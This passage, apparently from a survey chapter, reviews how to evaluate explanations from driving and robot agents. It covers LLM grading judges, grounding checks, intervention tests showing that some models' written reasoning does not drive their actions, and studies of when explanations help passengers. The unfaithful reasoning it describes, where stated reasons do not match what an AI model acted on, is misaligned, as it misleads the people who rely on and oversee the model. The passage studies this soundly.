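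In *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared such scores with human judgements of answers about driving. In their benchmark, a model answers questions about a four-second video, such as what the car is doing and why. The test set has 500 questions, each with two human answers. The table shows some of their examples. Its last column gives the probability that each answer is correct, as estimated by Lingo-Judge, a grading model they trained.

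| Human answer | Model's answer | Correct? | CIDEr | Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic lights are showing green | The traffic lights are showing red | No | 329.4 | 0.05 |
| I can see 3 cyclists | I can see two cyclists | No | 150.3 | 0.05 |
| None | There are no cars driving in my direction | Yes | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Stop, Red light | I am stopping because the traffic lights to go straight are red | Yes | 18.6 | 0.95 |
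| There is no zebra crossing | No, there are no vehicles stopped at the zebra crossing | No | 106.2 | 0.93 |

None of the 15 models in the comparison averaged more than 67 on CIDEr, so the false answer about the traffic lights scored nearly five times the best model's average.

Word-overlap scores are less misleading when averaged over a whole test set. Marcu and colleagues ranked the 15 models and two groups of people by each score and by human ratings. For the three overlap scores, the rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.84 and 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. But overlap scores favour models that have learned the references' style. People rated GPT-4V, a general model, about as highly as a model fine-tuned on LingoQA (57% each), yet GPT-4V's BLEU score was less than half as high (6.3 against 15.0). Comparing a fine-tuned explainer with a general model on BLEU will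 therefore mostly measure the effect of fine-tuning.

### A judge trained on driving answers

Lingo-Judge is a small language model that receives the question, a human answer and the model's answer. It outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. Marcu and colleagues trained it on earlier models' answers that people had marked right or wrong. Because each test question has two human answers, the judge compares the output with each and keeps the higher probability:

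$$S = \max_{j}\, F(\text{output}, \text{reference}_j)$$

Lingo-Judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's scores, and it agreed with people on 95% of individual answers in a held-out set. GPT-4 did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.94 and 91% agreement, but it took at least 13 minutes to grade the test set, compared with about ten seconds for Lingo-Judge.

Lingo-Judge agreed with people much less often on unfamiliar styles of answer. On the long answers of the model Fuyu, its accuracy fell to 65%, and it rated 45% of the answers correct while people rated only 18% correct. For two general models, GPT-4V and LLaVA, its accuracy was mostly between 78% and 84%. The 95% figure therefore applies to short answers like those in its training data. A builder whose agent writes longer explanations would have to measure the agreement again.

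Lingo-Judge also doesn't take the video as input, which is probably why it gave a probability of 0.93 to the answer in the table that implies a nonexistent zebra crossing. That answer is worded much like the human one. An explanation can contain the same kind of error. "I am slowing down because nobody has left the crossing yet" would mislead a passenger even if the car were right to slow down.

### General language models as judges

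Most recent work uses a general language model with written grading instructions, which needs no training and can grade any kind of text. The instructions affect the grader's errors. In one of Marcu and colleagues' examples, a model gave the wrong colour for a traffic light, but GPT-4 assessed it as having "accurately stated its colour". They had instructed GPT-4 to show empathy and give credit for partly correct answers, which may have encouraged such leniency. Partial credit is a poor rule for explanations because one wrong word can make the whole reason false.

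Averaging can hide the same mistake. The grading instructions in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) tell GPT-4o mini to score driving explanations from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including common sense, repetition, missing details and hallucination. If an explanation scored 9 on nine qualities and 1 on hallucination, its average would still be 8.2.

Judges agree with people best on narrow questions whose answers they can look up. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several judges on 100 responses about unusual road situations. The best, DeepSeek-V3, compared each response with a reference and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 with people. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 0.96 would mean about two disagreements in 100 if half the responses were right. Five repeated runs differed by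 less than a percentage point, but this shows only that the judge is consistent, and it could be repeating the same mistakes. In the Pinocchio study, Gemini agreed with people less closely on the looser question of whether one part of an explanation follows from another.

Agreement between two language-model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *CausalDriveBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o graded models' reasoning, and their scores correlated at 0.97, but both might still be too generous to fluent text.

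### Current scores

In 2023, the best model on LingoQA scored about 61% on Lingo-Judge, compared with 97% for people. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) introduces a driving model that scores 79.4%. Its developers found Lingo-Judge lenient and inconsistent, so they used another language model, Qwen-Plus, as the judge in their main comparison.

They also built a more demanding test, PAI-AV-CoC, from NVIDIA driving recordings. The model explains a driving decision, and a judge extracts the decision and the key objects from the explanation. An explanation passes overall only if both are correct.

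| Model | LingoQA, Qwen-Plus judge | Key objects correct | Decision correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 77.8% | 65.3% | 55.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.4% | 8.9% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 64.0% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 58.8% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 5.7% |

The measured gap between Qwen-Drive-1.0 and the other models is probably larger than the real one. Its developers wrote the test, trained the model on similar explanations of the same kind of recordings, and used another Qwen model as the judge. The test also requires a fixed output format, and the developers acknowledge that Alpamayo 1.5's low score may reflect trouble with the format rather than weak reasoning.

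The separate columns are more informative than the ranking. Qwen-Drive-1.0 gave the right decision with the wrong objects in 14% of cases, and the right objects with the wrong decision in 24%. A single grade would combine these two faults, which a developer would fix in different ways.

### Four checks to keep apart

The score for an agent that has to justify its actions should separate at least four questions. In this invented example, a chair blocks a robot's way straight ahead, a picture hangs on the wall, and the passage to the right ends in a locked door.

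| Check | Explanation or behaviour that fails it |
|---|---|
| Are the named objects present? | "I am turning left because a table blocks the path." |
| Is the named cause relevant? | "I am turning left because there is a picture on the wall." |
| Was the alternative available? | "I am turning left because going right would take longer." |
| Does the sentence match the action? | The robot announces a left turn and goes right. |

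The first check is easiest in a simulator, which keeps a list of the objects in the scene. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated drives that each contain one critical feature, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. Three language models, given the feature's true type and position, labelled each explanation by majority vote. Their labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 samples (kappa above 0.94).

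The check has to cover an object's properties as well as its presence. When the vehicle was 10 to 20 metres from a traffic light, explanations from the driving model ORION mentioned the light at least 99% of the time but gave the right colour in only 54% to 70% of cases. In the pedestrian scenes, 60% to 72% of ORION's explanations included objects that weren't there, compared with 3% to 21% for two Alpamayo models.

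An explainer can also name the right object by guessing. A language model fine-tuned on LingoQA without any images still scored 39%, because some questions have predictable answers. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. For "Is this a healthy meal?", an explanation should mention the hot dog in one picture and the vegetables in the other. A builder could run the same test by photographing the corridor with and without the chair. If the explanation mentions a chair both times, the explainer has learned to mention chairs whether or not one is there.

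Scoring an explanation's relevance requires more than a list of objects. *CausalDriveBench* divides the visible objects in 850 recorded driving scenes into three groups. An object is active if removing it would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing. Anything else, such as a parked car well out of the way, is a distractor. Taken literally, the definition of an active object misses some causes. If two pedestrians are crossing together, removing either one would leave the car stopped, so neither counts as active.

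The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models scored below chance, partly because answers in an unusable format counted as wrong. The driving models were on average 6.8 percentage points less accurate on distractors than on active objects, so they tended to treat irrelevant objects as causes.

Judges may have the same tendency. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the benchmark's causal labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the scenes. Nine in ten of their edits changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to distractor. The prompts may have been partly responsible, but a language model's decisions about what is relevant still need human checks.

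The third check matters for contrastive explanations. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The car could instead have slowed gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. An explanation can justify braking hard over slowing gently only if slowing gently was physically possible, which depends on the distance and speed. A judge that reads only the text can't determine this, so the builder needs a simulator or a planner to try the alternative. PAI-AV-CoC and VLADriveBench don't include this check.

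For the fourth check, a program can convert the movement into simple terms and compare them with the text, as NVIDIA did for Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward. The result depends on when the comparison is made. When a stopped car blocked the road 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's text and movement matched only 13% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such mismatches near an obstacle to the text still calling for slowing down when the car had already slowed to a crawl. The Alpamayo models had also never trained in this simulator, while ORION had, so the comparison between them is uneven.

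### Two robots with the same score

A robot can pass all four checks without acting for the stated reason, like the arm that always took the leftmost object. For example, a robot that always turns left in the corridor may output the same explanation as one that turns left because it detects the chair.

Any score that uses only the sentence, the scene and the movement must be the same for both robots, however good the judge is.

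ORION shows that this can happen in practice. Its text and movement matched more consistently than those of the Alpamayo models. But when Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that made it plan a shorter path, shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, so the text's meaning did not cause the change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* also warns that a model can score well on both its text and its path while relying on some shortcut to plan the path. Telling the two robots apart requires changing something, such as removing the chair to see which robot still turns left.

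## Testing whether the stated reason drove the action

Removing the chair from the corridor is an intervention, and interventions turn faithfulness into something an experiment can measure. To test a stated reason directly, the builder holds the observation fixed, changes the reason, and checks whether the action changes as the new reason requires. For an agent that writes a trace $z$ before it acts, the test compares

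$$\pi(a \mid z, o) \quad \text{with} \quad \pi(a \mid z', o)$$

where $o$ is the same observation in both cases and $z'$ is the edited trace. Agreement for every sensible edit means that the trace played no part in the choice, but a difference is not enough to show faithfulness. If the edited trace has a chair blocking the path and the robot speeds up, the text has affected the action but is a poor guide to it.

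Many policies choose actions partly at random, so the builder should first run the original trace several times to see how much the action varies by chance. An edit has had an effect only if it changes the action more than that.

Foutter and colleagues, who trained the Pinocchio judge, separate functional reasoning, which improves an agent's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the agent made them. Success rates don't test for faithful reasoning, because a policy can use its text to choose actions without succeeding more often.

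### Four interventions

Suppose the robot arm has written "The glass is near the edge and could fall. Pick up the glass" and is about to reach for it.

The simplest test is to remove the trace. If the arm makes the same movement without any text, the text was not necessary for that movement. A changed movement is harder to interpret, because a policy trained with traces may act strangely without one, whatever the trace contained. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a second policy that never reasons in words, as Chen and colleagues did for ECoT. But comparing two different networks tests whether the task requires written reasoning, not whether the first network uses what it writes.

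Cutting the trace short shows when the policy's action was fixed. The builder stops the text after each sentence and makes the policy act immediately. If the arm already heads for the glass before the trace mentions the edge, the sentence about the edge came too late to be the reason.

Replacing the text is more informative, because the builder can choose what to change. Substituting gibberish of the same length shows whether the action depends on the text's meaning or only on some text being present. A paraphrase should not change the action. To test the reason itself, the builder can change the first sentence to "The mug is near the edge" and let the policy write the rest. If the policy continues with "Pick up the mug" and the arm picks it up, the reason affected the command and the command affected the arm.

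However, an edited reason often contradicts the camera image. An arm that ignores a false sentence about the mug may be ignoring its text altogether, or sensibly checking the text against the image. Editing facts that the camera can't show helps distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example of the blocked door, changing "the box is light" to "the box is too heavy" should make the robot go left instead of pushing if the stated reason drives its action.

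The last test changes the scene so that the reason no longer holds, and lets the agent write its own text. Moving the glass to a safe spot while keeping it leftmost would expose the arm that always takes the leftmost object, because that arm would still take the glass. Kenny and colleagues made this kind of change when they removed the traffic cone. If an arm changes its choice, the position of the glass mattered, but the arm could have used the image rather than the text. The builder therefore also needs to test the arm by editing the text.

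| Edit the reason, keep the scene | Change the scene so the reason is false | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes to fit | Action changes to fit | The agent acts on this reason, at least partly through its text |
| No change | Action changes to fit | The fact matters, but the text is at most a report of it |
| Action changes to fit | No change | The text steers the agent, but the agent didn't update it |
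| No change | No change | The stated reason did not drive the action |

An explanation in the second row can still be accurate, like a speedometer. It just can't be used to steer.

An edit also has to cover all the text that conveys the decision. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* edits the whole explanation for the Alpamayo models and, for ORION, the justification that follows the recommended action. If the recommendation stays in place, the car may follow it, so an unchanged path would not show that the model ignores its text. The researchers considered three other driving models but left them out because their designs offered no place to make such an edit. A builder who wants to run these tests should therefore make the text editable from the start.

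### The action after each part of the trace

Duan and colleagues, who sped up ECoT by reusing earlier thoughts, turned the cutting test into a score called action faithfulness. If the full trace has $N$ parts and leads to the action $A$, they force the policy to act after only the first $i$ parts and record the result, $A_i$. The score is the L1 distance between the two actions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers:

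$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1 = \sum_k \lvert A_{i,k} - A_k \rvert$$

A high score means the action depended on the remaining parts of the trace. In this invented example, an action is a movement forward, left and up, measured in centimetres.

| Trace written so far | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Task and plan | (1, 2, 0) | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Everything up to the move command | (4, 0, −0.5) | 0.5 |
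| Full trace | (4, 0, −1) | 0 |

Duan and colleagues plotted the scores over 1,000 steps of simulated robot-arm tasks. Fast ECoT scored about the same as the original ECoT at most points. It scored slightly lower when the policy had to act without the list of visible objects, and the asynchronous version generally scored lower. The researchers suspect that delay caused both drops, since a position from an earlier step is less useful for choosing the current movement.

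The scores were also notably low when the policy had written no reasoning, meaning that its action without a trace was already close to the final one. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy's starting point, OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning.

That pattern makes the other scores hard to interpret. If the policy needed information from the trace, removing the whole trace should do at least as much harm as removing half. In the example, the arm moves almost correctly with no text but incorrectly when the policy is given only the task and plan. The policy never saw half-written traces in training, so a high score for a partial trace may partly reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Comparing each cut with an equally long piece of irrelevant text would help separate these two effects. The score also depends on how movement, rotation and the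 gripper are scaled, because a real action combines them in one sum.

### DriveMind: removing the reasoning, then the car's own motion

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether driving models plan from their reasoning. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan's recordings of real driving. Each scene has camera images and text giving the car's current motion, past positions and route. A model trained on these scenes learns to write an explanation and then a path. GPT-4.1 wrote the example explanations after seeing the path the human driver went on to take, so these too are reasons fitted to a known action.

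Because DriveMind keeps the inputs separate, the researchers could train versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different parts missing. They tested each version on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score measures how the car drives when the plan controls it in simulation. The table gives results for three-second plans.

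| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No past positions or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| No past positions, current motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

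Removing the reasoning changed the scores by about 0.2 points at most. Removing the motion and route inputs lowered them by 38 points in one test and 13 in the other.

The large drop could reflect any planner's need to know how fast the car is going, which a set of still pictures doesn't show, though Song and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the models take a shortcut. The third row is more informative because a model with no view of the road did as well as one given all the inputs. Over three seconds, then, the car's motion and route predict almost all of what the test measures, which left very little for the reasoning to add.

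The table compares separately trained networks. For a more direct test, the researchers took the model trained with everything and replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its scores fell only to 92.39 and 92.17. The rest of the reasoning stayed in place, so the model could in principle have recovered the right decision from its own analysis. Contradictory camera images also made almost no difference, which suggests that the model was using neither the stated decision nor the images.

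They then left the reasoning unchanged and altered a competing input. In a version with extra reinforcement learning, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. In every output they inspected, the text supported the correct turn but the path went the other way. This is the most persuasive of their tests because it shows that the path followed the car's past motion. In another test, adding a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.9 metres on average, more than twice the error the false speed would cause by itself.

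The researchers also measured where the network's attention went while it generated the path.

| Part of the network | Motion and route inputs | Its own reasoning | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 11.5% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| Middle layer | 17.9% | 21.1% | 2.5% |
| Final layer | 27.0% | 19.4% | 1.8% |

The remaining attention went to other text. These percentages don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that planning relies almost exclusively on the motion and route inputs. The reasoning got more attention than those inputs in the first two rows and about a fifth of the attention in the last. As with the BDD-X driving controller, attention to something doesn't mean it changed the output. The swapped decision and the mirrored history are much better evidence.

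From these results, the researchers propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that current training produces reasoning as a by-product that the plan doesn't depend on. A second model family gave similar results. So did GPT-4o, which described a scene correctly but planned a path that followed the false motion input. Reinforcement learning didn't make the plan depend on the reasoning either. However, its rewards covered position, speed and output format, not whether the path fitted the text, so this result isn't evidence against methods such as Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward.

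### CausalDriveBench: five reasons at one green light

*CausalDriveBench* includes a replacement test on a single scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced each model's reasoning with five different texts, one at a time. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another described the light turning red and called for emergency braking. The other three called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text controlled the car's path, the five texts would produce clearly different paths.

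They repeated the test with the camera images hidden, with the record of the car's motion hidden, and with both hidden. OpenREAD and Alpamayo 1.5 are driving models, and the other two are general vision-language models.

| Inputs besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
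| Images only | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect | Unusable paths | Unusable paths |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect | Unusable paths | Unusable paths |

The researchers say the paths were nearly identical whenever images or motion history were available, and they call the reasoning ornamental. OpenREAD is a partial exception, because it responded to the text when given motion history but no images. The entries are judgements from plotted paths, with no measured distances, and one scene can't establish how a model behaves in general. An unchanged path isn't always a fault, since a car that brakes hard at a visibly green light because of a false sentence would be dangerous.

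In a larger experiment in the same benchmark, the researchers described in words up to 1,000 changes to recorded scenes, for example that the light had been red, and asked each driving model for the path that would result. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. The figure was only 34.0% for Alpamayo 1.5, but its path changed meaningfully in the right direction in just 16.8% of cases. The path of the best model, WiseAD, did so in 48.7%.

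This test changed the question rather than the model's own trace, so it shows whether words can change the path at all, not whether the trace is faithful. Words apparently can change Alpamayo 1.5's path, even allowing for some chance variation, so its complete lack of response at the green light looks less typical.

### Cases where the text changed the action

Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, unlike ORION's, had a strong causal effect on its driving. They also found that visual salience limited how much the text influenced the path.

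Karnik and colleagues give the example of a junction with a green light for traffic going straight and a yellow arrow for traffic turning left. Alpamayo 1.5 was turning left, but its text cited the green light and it kept going. When the researchers substituted text that cited the yellow arrow and called for stopping, the car slowed towards a stop. The average distance between the human driver's path and the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

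They also looked for the effect when TRUST corrected the model's text on the 300 hard clips. The number of statements that called for braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The slowing per statement grew by only about a quarter, so most of the increase came from the larger number of statements, some of which may have accompanied braking that would have happened anyway. The researchers also compared the speed at each statement with the lowest of three later readings, which makes slowing easier to find.

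With TRUST, the car's average excess over the human driver's speed fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second, which is a better sign. The runs with and without TRUST used the same frozen model and clips, so the corrected text probably caused the drop.

Results for robot arms also conflict. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of success on tasks where only language specified the goal. Karnik and colleagues tested the same model, DeepThinkVLA, with its instruction intact and found no such benefit.

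| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success in 100 attempts | Gripper command differs from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Reasoning with the stated action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though the test could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 points. The last column shows that altering the text did change the gripper's actions. But reversing the stated action changed them less often than gibberish did, so the meaning of the words seems to have had little influence. Some of the differences in the gripper's actions may also have built up during each attempt, since a robot that has moved differently sees a different scene at the next step.

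### When other inputs already settle the action

Most of these results fit the explanation that the trace matters when the policy can't work out the action from its other inputs. Training plausibly explains why. Even without reasoning, the DriveMind model planned paths that averaged only 0.33 metres from the human driver's, and the model with reasoning had the same average. Using the text could hardly have reduced this error, so training did little to make the network learn to use it.

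An agent normally writes its trace from the same inputs it uses to act, so the trace adds no information about the scene unless it preserves something from an earlier moment or someone else wrote part of it. It can still help by setting out intermediate steps that are hard for the network to compute all at once, much as a person may need to write down a long multiplication.

DeepThinkVLA provides some of the best evidence that reasoning matters more when the other inputs lack information the agent needs. Its reasoning made a large difference when the other inputs did not supply the right goal, and no detectable difference when the instruction did. The two studies used different tasks and edits, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In OpenREAD, too, the text had no effect when the model had images, some effect when it had only motion history, and a clear effect when it had neither.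 Roy and colleagues deliberately produced the same result by erasing their duck-collecting agent's memory and leaving it only its message. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, writing a trace added nothing on narrow simulated tasks but seemed to help on more varied real ones.

Alpamayo 1.5 at the green light is the clearest exception. With the images and motion history both hidden, the text was its only remaining information, yet the five texts still made no difference. Hiding both inputs may have put the model in a situation so unlike its training that its behaviour means little. Alternatively, removing other information may not be enough to make a policy use the text, and the policy must also have learned from cases in which the text was useful. The second possibility would explain why Roy and colleagues had to erase their agent's memory during training.

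The explanation could also become impossible to refute. The yellow arrow was visible in the camera images, so Alpamayo 1.5 could have worked out that it should stop. Someone defending the explanation can reply that two signals made the scene confusing, but they could say something similar about any scene in which the text turns out to matter.

To avoid this, a builder has to measure the difficulty of each scene before editing any text. One way is to train a policy without reasoning and record how far its action is from the correct one in each scene. The builder then edits the reasoning policy's trace. If the explanation is right, the edits will move the action more in scenes where the policy without reasoning did badly. If they move it equally in easy and difficult scenes, the explanation is wrong. The explanation would also be wrong if a policy still ignored the text after training on many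 scenes that only the text could settle.

DriveMind's models could provide a quick check. Song and colleagues swapped the driving decision only in the model that had its motion and route inputs. The same swap in the model trained without those inputs should reduce performance by far more than 0.2 points, because that model can't continue the car's recent motion. Another negligible loss would be strong evidence against the explanation.

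When testing an agent before use, the choice of scenes matters as much as the choice of intervention. If the test scenes are mostly routine driving, the car's speed and recent path will predict most actions, and the text will appear useless even if it matters at junctions. Matched pairs of scenes avoid this problem. For example, a car can approach the same junction at the same speed and on the same route, once with a red light and once with a green one. Its motion history is the same in both scenes, so it has to use the image, the text or both to tell them apart. Swapping the two texts while leaving the images unchanged then shows which one it follows.

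## Choosing when to speak and how much to say

An explanation can describe the agent accurately and still come too late or distract the person it is meant to help. A driver has little attention to spare for it, a blind person walking with a robot has to hear it, and an operator at a desk has time to reread it. The builder therefore has to decide when the agent should explain itself, what it should say, which medium it should use, and whether it should wait to be asked.

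### What, why or both before a car brakes

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered, but the car braked by itself in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", while a fourth heard nothing.

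Afterwards, the students rated their feelings and the car. The simulator also recorded collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car crossed the edge of the road.

The students felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both the action and the reason. They also rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when the message included the reason. Of the six driving measures, only crossings of the road edge differed. Students who heard only "Car is braking" crossed it 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the action alone led drivers to leave responsibility to the car, but they didn't measure this.

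People therefore drove most safely with the message they liked least. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both the action and the reason in critical situations, and the reason alone elsewhere. Only drivers' feelings support giving the reason alone, because the reason-only message, "Obstacle ahead", made no difference to driving compared with silence. The driving result also needs to be replicated, because even if the messages had no effect, six independent tests would have about a 6% chance of producing at least one result at the reported level (p < 0.01).

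### Before or after the action

To study the timing of explanations, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people use a simulated automated car that explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. They expected more information to increase trust and reduce anxiety, but it didn't always. According to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted. In another study by an overlapping team, described in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), drivers also preferred to hear the explanation just before the action.

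An explanation given after a sudden stop can't prepare anyone for it, but it can still correct a mistaken idea about the cause, as the display did for Kenny and colleagues' safety driver at the traffic cone.

### A display on real roads

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested visual explanations with passengers in real vehicles, using mixed-reality equipment. The explanations showed what the vehicle perceived, what it was attending to, or both, and appeared either constantly or only in risky situations.

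Showing passengers what the vehicle had detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding to mental load. This description of the scene helped these passengers even though it did not explain why the vehicle behaved as it did. It may have reassured them that the car had noticed what they had noticed. However, feeling safer is an improvement only if the car is safe enough to justify it.

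*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* summarises the timing result as a preference for explanations in critical and risky traffic rather than continuous information. Kim and colleagues conclude more cautiously that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers have too much information. *To Explain or Not to Explain* also found that people mostly want explanations in emergencies and near-crashes.

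*TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that data on passengers' body movement and physiology were key to predicting when they wanted an explanation.

### A robot guide dog that offers a choice

Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, built a talking guide-dog robot at the State University of New York at Binghamton. If its user says "I'm thirsty", a language model picks out possible destinations and a planner plans a route to each. The robot might then offer the kitchen, three minutes away through one door, or the water fountain, one minute away with no doors. The user chooses by comparing the planner's figures, which are like the action values of the robot facing the box. On the way, the robot describes the surroundings when it enters a new area or after a long silence.

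The researchers recruited seven people, aged 40 to 68, as legally blind participants, then excluded one who reported not meeting the vision requirement. Each walked to a conference room under three conditions and rated the robot from 1 to 5. In all three conditions, they could state their destination in words before setting off.

| Statement | Silent on the way | Scene descriptions | Scene descriptions and route options |
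|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot helps, compared with other tools | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can easily communicate with the robot | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| I prefer a guide dog to the robot | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

With six people, a difference of 0.17 means that one person changed one rating by one point. The apparent fall in the safety rating is no larger than that, and Hayamizu and colleagues report no significance tests. They interpret the last row as a preference for the robot, but the statement is about preferring a real dog. If participants answered it as worded, the version that talked most increased their preference for a real dog.

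An operator steered the robot for safety, so the study tested the robot's speech but not its navigation. The scene descriptions were meant to help people know where they were, but the study didn't measure whether they did.

The researchers used a simulation to estimate how much time offering route options saves, with GPT-4 playing the user on three errands. Including the options made the conversation about 31 words longer, which adds 12 seconds at 2.5 words per second. The simulated user then always chose the nearer destination, which saved 59 seconds of walking. A real person might accept a longer walk to avoid a door, so the average saving could be smaller. Still, the calculation shows that extra talk is worthwhile when the options differ and the person can still choose between them.

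### Captions and questions during a mission

An operator who supervises a distant robot can't see its surroundings directly. *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) compared three styles of explanation by showing videos of simulated sea vehicles to 21 people from robotics companies and universities. Causal explanations, which gave the reason for the vehicle's behaviour, appeared automatically as captions. Participants had to select a "what if" question to get a counterfactual explanation, or a "why not" question to get a contrastive one.

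The participants then answered questions about the vehicle's internal state, its surroundings and its decisions. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%.

| Style | All questions | Internal state | Surroundings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 76% | 68% | 47% | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 60% | 56% | 77% | 55% |
| Contrastive | 70% | 36% | 78% | 76% |

The causal captions stated the reasons for the vehicle's decisions, so people may have scored perfectly on decisions only because they had read the captions. Their low score on surroundings suggests that they absorbed less of the rest, and Gavriilidis and colleagues think the captions may not have given them enough time.

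These results don't establish which style is best. The percentages correspond to about 63 answers per style, so the causal and contrastive totals differ by only four answers. The styles also differed in delivery, since only the causal explanations came unprompted. Every participant had explanations, so the study can't show how many questions people could have answered from the video alone.

It would be sensible for an agent to give a short causal explanation unprompted and save contrastive ones for people who ask. In the study's training data, the contrastive explanations were about 45% longer than the causal ones.

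### What talking costs

Drivers may ask for more information than they can use safely. In a simulator study with 39 people, Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to hazards.

Speech also takes time. At 2.5 words per second, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second, while "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three. If the longer message starts one second before the car brakes, the driver hears the word "obstacle" only after braking has begun. "Obstacle ahead, braking" would give both facts in just over a second, with the reason first. No group in Koo and colleagues' study heard this wording, so it would need its own test.

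An agent that writes out its reasoning before speaking adds a further delay, sometimes of several seconds. For emergencies, a builder can prepare short messages in advance for the agent to choose from.

Language models tend to make the problem worse. Mazzola and colleagues warn that the models' explanations can be wordy and disrupt an interaction, especially in a group. They recommend using gestures and other bodily cues as well as speech. The three general models that Gavriilidis and colleagues tried before fine-tuning often added unnecessary material.

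In a second study, the same 21 people chose among explanations for three situations. They chose templates written by experts 70% of the time and explanations from a language model 15% of the time, and liked both or neither the rest of the time. These figures overstate the advantage of templates, because each situation offered two templates and only one model explanation. Someone choosing a single explanation at random would pick a template 67% of the time. When participants chose a single explanation, they picked a template 82% of the time, so they still favoured templates.

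But short messages can hide mistakes. A passenger who hears "obstacle ahead" can't tell that the car has mistaken a plastic bag for a child. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares vague and detailed spoken explanations in virtual reality, partly to find out whether passengers benefit from detail that exposes a vehicle's errors.

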